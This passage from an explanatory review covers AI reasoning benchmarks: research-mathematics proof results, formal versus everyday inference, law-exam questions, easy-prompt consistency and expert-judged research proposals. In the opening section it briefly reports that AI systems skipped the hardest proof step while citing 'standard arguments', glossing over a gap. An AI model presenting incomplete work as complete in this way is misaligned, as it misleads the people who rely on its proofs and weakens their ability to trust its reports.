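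Those systems did more than repeat a stored answer, since the old proof didn't apply directly. But they had a similar proof to follow, and Abouzaid and colleagues found that systems generally did best when a problem resembled published results. On a problem about random processes, by contrast, one system found a correct approach that was different from the contributors' own and impressed the referees. No system made substantial progress on a problem in metric geometry. Systems repeatedly worked through routine steps in detail but passed over the hardest one, sometimes citing "standard arguments".

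For the third batch, in October 2026, the limit on the human proofs rose to 12 pages, and a wrong solution could receive a negative score. First Proof (2026) gave each of five systems 24 hours and no human help. The table lists base models from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) and scores from *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026).

| System | Base models | Correct out of 10 |
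|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra, with other GPT, Claude and Gemini models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | 0 |

Siege abstained on five of the ten problems and solved three of the other five. Together, the systems solved all ten.

Seven correct answers out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 40% to 89%. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than it had in the second batch, and GPT-6 Astra solved two more than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro had. First Proof describes this as an improvement. It probably is one, but *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against pooling the batches because both the problems and the scoring changed.

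How a system uses its base model seems to matter here too. ProofCouncil, which makes many calls to several models, cost $1,888 to run, compared with $36 for GPT-6 Astra alone. MerLean was built partly on GPT-6 Astra but solved fewer problems than that model did alone, so a system's low score doesn't show that the underlying model couldn't have found the proofs.

### From research proofs back to logic scores

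These results are hard to explain by format effects or remembered answers. They also count against the idea that models can reason only within the templates of artificial puzzles. But developers train these models heavily on mathematics. A model may have been trained on a very large number of proofs before being tested on an unpublished theorem, and outsiders can't measure how similar the theorem is to those proofs.

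Outsiders can't run the models behind many of the strongest results, so they can't test these models on reworded logic problems or with a different answer format, or check whether a model's logic scores fit its results in mathematics. OpenAI also published the prompts for only ten of its 372 results. The systems in First Proof's third batch are easier to study, since Humanize runs on a model that anyone can download and the others call commercial models available to the public.

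GPT-6 Astra's success in research mathematics in October 2026 also doesn't show whether o3's earlier skill at constructing countermodels came from general reasoning or practice on that task. An experiment could test whether training on logic improves mathematics by giving one copy of a model extra training on logic alone, then comparing both copies on unpublished proofs. The ScaleLogic experiments came close to this design and found gains in contest mathematics, but they used small models and tests that graded final answers.

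## Everyday and informal reasoning

Formal deduction tasks state every premise, but everyday arguments leave many out. Someone who says "The shop's lights are off, so it must be closed" assumes that the shop keeps its lights on when it is open. Adding that premise makes the argument valid, but the premise is only usually true, so the conclusion loses its support if a neighbour mentions a power cut. In a valid argument, the conclusion still follows from the premises when new information is added, because a further premise only narrows the situations in which the conclusion has to be true.

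People also expect the premises of an everyday argument to be relevant to its conclusion, and competent people who agree on the facts may disagree about whether the argument is good. This disagreement makes an answer key hard to write, though not always impossible. For example, a law school exam can ask about an informal argument and still have one official answer. But there is no official answer to a question such as which of two research projects is more worthwhile, and a program can't check the response.

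### Ten patterns of inference

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, from October 2026, Kentaro Ozeki and colleagues at Keio University compared four open reasoning models with three ordinary ones on 200 short arguments, 20 for each of ten patterns. The models had to decide whether each conclusion followed from its premises, answering "yes", "no" or "undetermined". The researchers labelled each pattern for whether it is valid in standard logic and for whether people generally accept it in everyday reasoning.

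The last two columns of the table show the percentage of the models' answers that matched the everyday label. The ordinary models were prompted to reason step by step.

| Example | Valid in standard logic? | Accepted in everyday reasoning? | Reasoning models | Ordinary models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is raining. If it rains, the ground is wet. So the ground is wet. | Yes | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |
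| The ground is not wet. If it rains, the ground is wet. So it is not raining. | Yes | Yes | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| 2 + 2 is not 5. So if 2 + 2 is 5, there is a blue car outside. | Yes | No | 1.3 | 40.0 |
| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | Yes | No | 12.5 | 50.0 |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | No | Yes | 36.3 | 80.0 |
| It might be raining or snowing. So it might be raining. | No | Yes | 58.8 | 96.7 |
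| You may take the train. So you may also not take it. | No | Yes | 16.3 | 38.3 |
| It might be raining. So it might not be raining. | No | Yes | 2.5 | 41.7 |
| It is raining. So it is raining and cold. | No | No | 100.0 | 88.3 |
| It must be raining or snowing. So it must be raining. | No | No | 100.0 | 90.0 |

The argument about the blue car is valid because classical logic treats "if A then B" as false only when A is true and B is false. Since 2 + 2 is not 5, A is false, so the statement is true regardless of what is parked outside, and no countermodel exists. In everyday speech, "if" suggests some connection between the two parts, and arithmetic has no connection with the car.

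The reasoning models almost always accepted such arguments. In one example, the premise was that the Eiffel Tower is not in London, and the conclusion was that if it is in London, Socrates was born in Greece. Qwen's reasoning model rewrote "if P then Q" as "not P, or Q", identified "not P" as true, and answered "yes". Logicians don't all agree with that answer. Relevance logic, a formal system that Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap developed in detail, rejects this pattern because it requires a connection between premises and conclusion. The "valid" label therefore means valid in the logic used in most textbooks, not in every formal logic.

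The cake example has the opposite mismatch. In standard logic, "you may have cake or fruit" is true even if only the fruit is allowed, so permission to have cake doesn't follow. But a guest who hears this would reasonably conclude that cake is allowed.

The reasoning models matched the two standards every time they agreed, while Llama 3.3, an ordinary model, accepted, or left undecided, about a fifth of the arguments that both standards reject. The reasoning models did worse than the ordinary models only on the six patterns where the standards conflict.

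### A bias, or a strict reading of "follows"

Ozeki and colleagues conclude that the reasoning models have a "formalist bias", and suggest that their training specialised them in formal reasoning. Another possibility is that the models answered a different question. The prompt used the phrase "follows from", which in a logic course means that the argument is valid. If a model read the phrase that way, its answers were correct. Some models in the study by Hasan and colleagues also seem to have answered a different question from the one intended by "Does it not follow".

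A second experiment helps to separate these explanations by varying the instructions. The models were told to consider what people would naturally infer, to use strict formal logic, or to decide for themselves which kind of reasoning was more appropriate. The table shows the percentage of everyday answers on the 120 arguments where the two labels conflict.

| Model | No extra instruction | Everyday | Formal | Model decides |
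|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (reasoning) | 17.8 | 51.4 | 0.0 | 19.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b (reasoning) | 8.9 | 48.9 | 0.0 | 29.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Think (reasoning) | 30.6 | 74.7 | 6.1 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking (reasoning) | 27.5 | 75.6 | 0.3 | 38.9 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct (ordinary) | 46.1 | 64.2 | 7.5 | 49.7 |
| Qwen3 30B Instruct (ordinary) | 59.2 | 80.3 | 2.5 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (ordinary) | 70.3 | 75.3 | 56.4 | 64.7 |

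The OLMo and Qwen pairs are the most useful comparisons because the two models in each pair should share a base model. This is less certain for the Qwen pair. The paper's description of the experiment lists the reasoning model at 80 billion parameters, but the results tables and sample responses list it at 30 billion, the same as the non-reasoning model. The 80 is probably a mistake, in which case the pair is matched.

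Without an extra instruction, the Qwen reasoning model gave everyday answers 32 points less often than the ordinary Qwen model. With the everyday instruction, the gap shrank to 5 points. The OLMo reasoning model went from 16 points below its ordinary counterpart to 10 points above it, although the ordinary model scored lower partly because it often answered "undetermined". When told which standard to use, these reasoning models could apply the everyday one about as well as their counterparts. Most of the original difference therefore seems to come from how the models interpreted the question.

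A model trained mainly on mathematics could easily come to treat "follows" as a technical term. This would be a practical weakness, since people rarely say which standard of reasoning they want when they ask a question, but it would not mean that the model is unable to reason informally.

The two gpt-oss models fit this explanation less well, because they gave the everyday answer only about half the time even when told to. The study included no non-reasoning counterparts for them, so it doesn't show whether reasoning training was responsible.

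Ozeki and colleagues also point out that the formal instruction worked better than the everyday one, with every model except Llama giving the formal answer at least 91% of the time. The gap may come from the labels as much as from the models. The formal labels follow from textbook logic, but the everyday labels come from discussions in philosophy and linguistics, and the researchers have yet to test them on people at scale. Someone who says "You may take the train" can add "in fact, you have to" without contradicting themselves, so a careful person might deny that permission to stay off the train follows. Until people take the same test, nobody knows whether 75% or 80% is a poor score. The 120 arguments are also variations on six patterns, so they are much less varied than their number suggests.

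### Exam questions about arguments

Entrance exams for law and business schools have tested informal reasoning for decades. In *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Abilities of Large Reasoning Models*, Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested seven reasoning models from early 2025 on LogiEval, a set of 6,235 questions they collected from these and other exams, including the Chinese civil service exam.

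On questions about analysing arguments, the models scored between 81.2% and 89.9%, and six of the seven beat the human test-takers' average of 85.2%. On syllogisms, which test formal deduction, they scored between 51.9% and 73.5%. Random guessing on these five-option questions would give 20%, although Liu and colleagues describe the lowest syllogism scores as nearly random.

This is the opposite of what one would expect if reasoning models were good only at formal problems. But the two kinds of question may differ in difficulty, and all the questions came from public practice materials, so the models may have seen many of them in training. The models averaged 38% on a harder subset of LogiEval, which Liu and colleagues built from questions that a smaller model got wrong. This method selects difficult questions, but also questions with a wrong or debatable answer key.

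Ku found that GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 scored close to the maximum on the logical reasoning section of the Law School Admission Test, which consists of short arguments in ordinary language. Newer models therefore have almost no room to improve on this kind of question. Both models' scores fell only slightly with thinking turned off, so most of their skill at these questions didn't depend on writing out a long chain of reasoning.

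The exams leave out some of what makes everyday reasoning hard. Exam writers present the whole argument in a paragraph and ensure that only one listed answer is defensible.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

High average scores can hide occasional failures on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured these failures with 544 easy prompts, grouped into 136 families of one original and three close variants. One prompt shows several coffee mugs, and the task is to count those at the front with no steam rising from them.

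The best five of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single attempt. Kelly and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which credits a model for a family of prompts only if it succeeds consistently across the variants and over repeated attempts. On this measure, the same five models averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the leading companies' models scored 18.6%.

If the strict score requires four correct attempts at each of the four prompts, a model has to be right 16 times in a row. With a 97% chance of success each time and independent errors, it would manage this for

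0.97^16 = 61%

of the families. The actual average was much higher, which suggests that the best models' errors were concentrated in a minority of families and that they were dependable on the rest. Those errors weren't complete inability either, since the five models could solve every family when the score gave credit for succeeding at least once.

Like the unpuzzles, the prompts are a collection of known weaknesses. An original prompt was included only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts, and the failure looked absurd. The results therefore don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general.

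These results also provide little evidence about informal reasoning. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and the test has only two families on causal reasoning and four on common sense about the physical world. More reasoning helped much less with the visual tasks than with text and symbols. This makes sense if the model misread the picture, because further deduction won't correct the misreading.

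### Judging research proposals

Tests of open-ended judgment need a substitute for an answer key. *TastyBench*, an early attempt, asked models which of two papers would gather citations faster. The models did badly, but the researchers suspected that citations were a flawed measure of a project's worth.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used expert preferences instead. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 AI safety research proposals, each in response to a motivating question. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

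At first, two researchers' preferences agreed only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues kept only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence after the discussion. They then required a gap of at least two points between the proposals' scores and limited how often any proposal could appear, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the key on these pairs 77% of the time. A more conventional calculation gives 83%, but it covers only 50 of the pairs.

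The best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 60%. The others all scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing, although each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. The lower-scoring models included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general tests of agentic work.

Disagreement among the experts lowers every score, but it doesn't explain why the models did so much worse than people. Suppose that each pair has a right answer, that the key matches it with probability q, and that a judge finds it with probability a. If their errors are independent, the judge's measured score is

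S = aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

If the other researchers are as accurate as the key, their score of 77% implies that both are right about 87% of the time. Fable 5's score of 60% then implies that it is right about 64% of the time. Correcting for errors in the key therefore widens the gap between the researchers and Fable 5 from 17 points to 23.

Part of the difference arises because the models often judged proposals on how well they answered their motivating questions, although the instructions told both researchers and models not to focus on this. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall score of 60% comes from the same setup, it must have scored only about 23% on the 18 pairs that shared a question. That is well below chance, as one would expect from a model that consistently used the wrong criterion. Removing the question raised the models'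 scores on those pairs by 17 points. Swapping the order of two proposals also changed the probabilities the models gave by up to 25 points.

More reasoning helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at low effort and 60% at maximum effort, but it didn't help most models. Of the five tested this way, only Fable 5 improved both when comparing two proposals and when scoring them one at a time.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models wrote fairly little and couldn't search the web. The test therefore measures quick judgments, and either group might do better with more time and information.

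### Is there a growing gap between checkable and open-ended tasks?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. Such a gap would fit the explanation that reasoning models' skills are confined to their training distribution, since reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers. As evidence of the gap, Kapoor and colleagues cite their own tests of AI agents on open-ended AI research, in which expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

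METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published further evidence in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment than at coding. They were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

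In AI safety research, Claude Opus 4.8 seems to have been better when it could use a benchmark to see which ideas worked. Researchers at Anthropic built agents from the model that searched the literature, proposed a way to correct a fault in a small model, trained the small model for about half an hour and measured the result on a benchmark. The agents reduced one fault at a time, using the scores to improve their methods over many rounds. Yet Opus 4.8 was no better than chance at choosing between the proposals in *TASTE*. But the agents could also try many ideas and keep the best, whereas *TASTE* requires a single judgment before anyone has run an experiment.

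Models also do worse on ordinary office work than their benchmark scores might suggest. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two at the top of its Capabilities Index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the length of tasks that models complete 80% of the time inside AI companies with estimates extrapolated from benchmarks. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google.

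These comparisons change several things at once. Real work involves missing context, unclear instructions, knowledge of how a particular organisation does things, and results that are hard to check. A new employee who reasons well might fail at it for these reasons. Choosing between research proposals also depends on knowing which techniques tend to work, so a low score doesn't necessarily show a lack of reasoning ability.

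Some tasks are both open-ended and checkable. Finding a proof in research mathematics takes an open-ended search, but experts or a program can check the finished proof, and models have become good at it. The law school exam shows that models can also handle informal arguments when the question has a definite answer. The weak results come mainly from tasks where success depends on expert judgment and developers have no easy way to reward a good answer during training, not from informal reasoning in general.

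The evidence that the gap is growing is weaker than the evidence that it exists. Models' scores on *TASTE* have shown no clear rise while their scores on checkable tasks have improved quickly, as we would expect if the gap were growing. But the test has a margin of error of 10 points, so it could easily miss a modest improvement. No model reaches Epoch AI's employee standard, and a pass mark alone can't show whether models are getting closer to it. Narayanan also accepts that agents could soon overcome their limits in creativity and judgment. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their open-ended tests regularly with newer models, which would show whether performance is flat or only rising more slowly.
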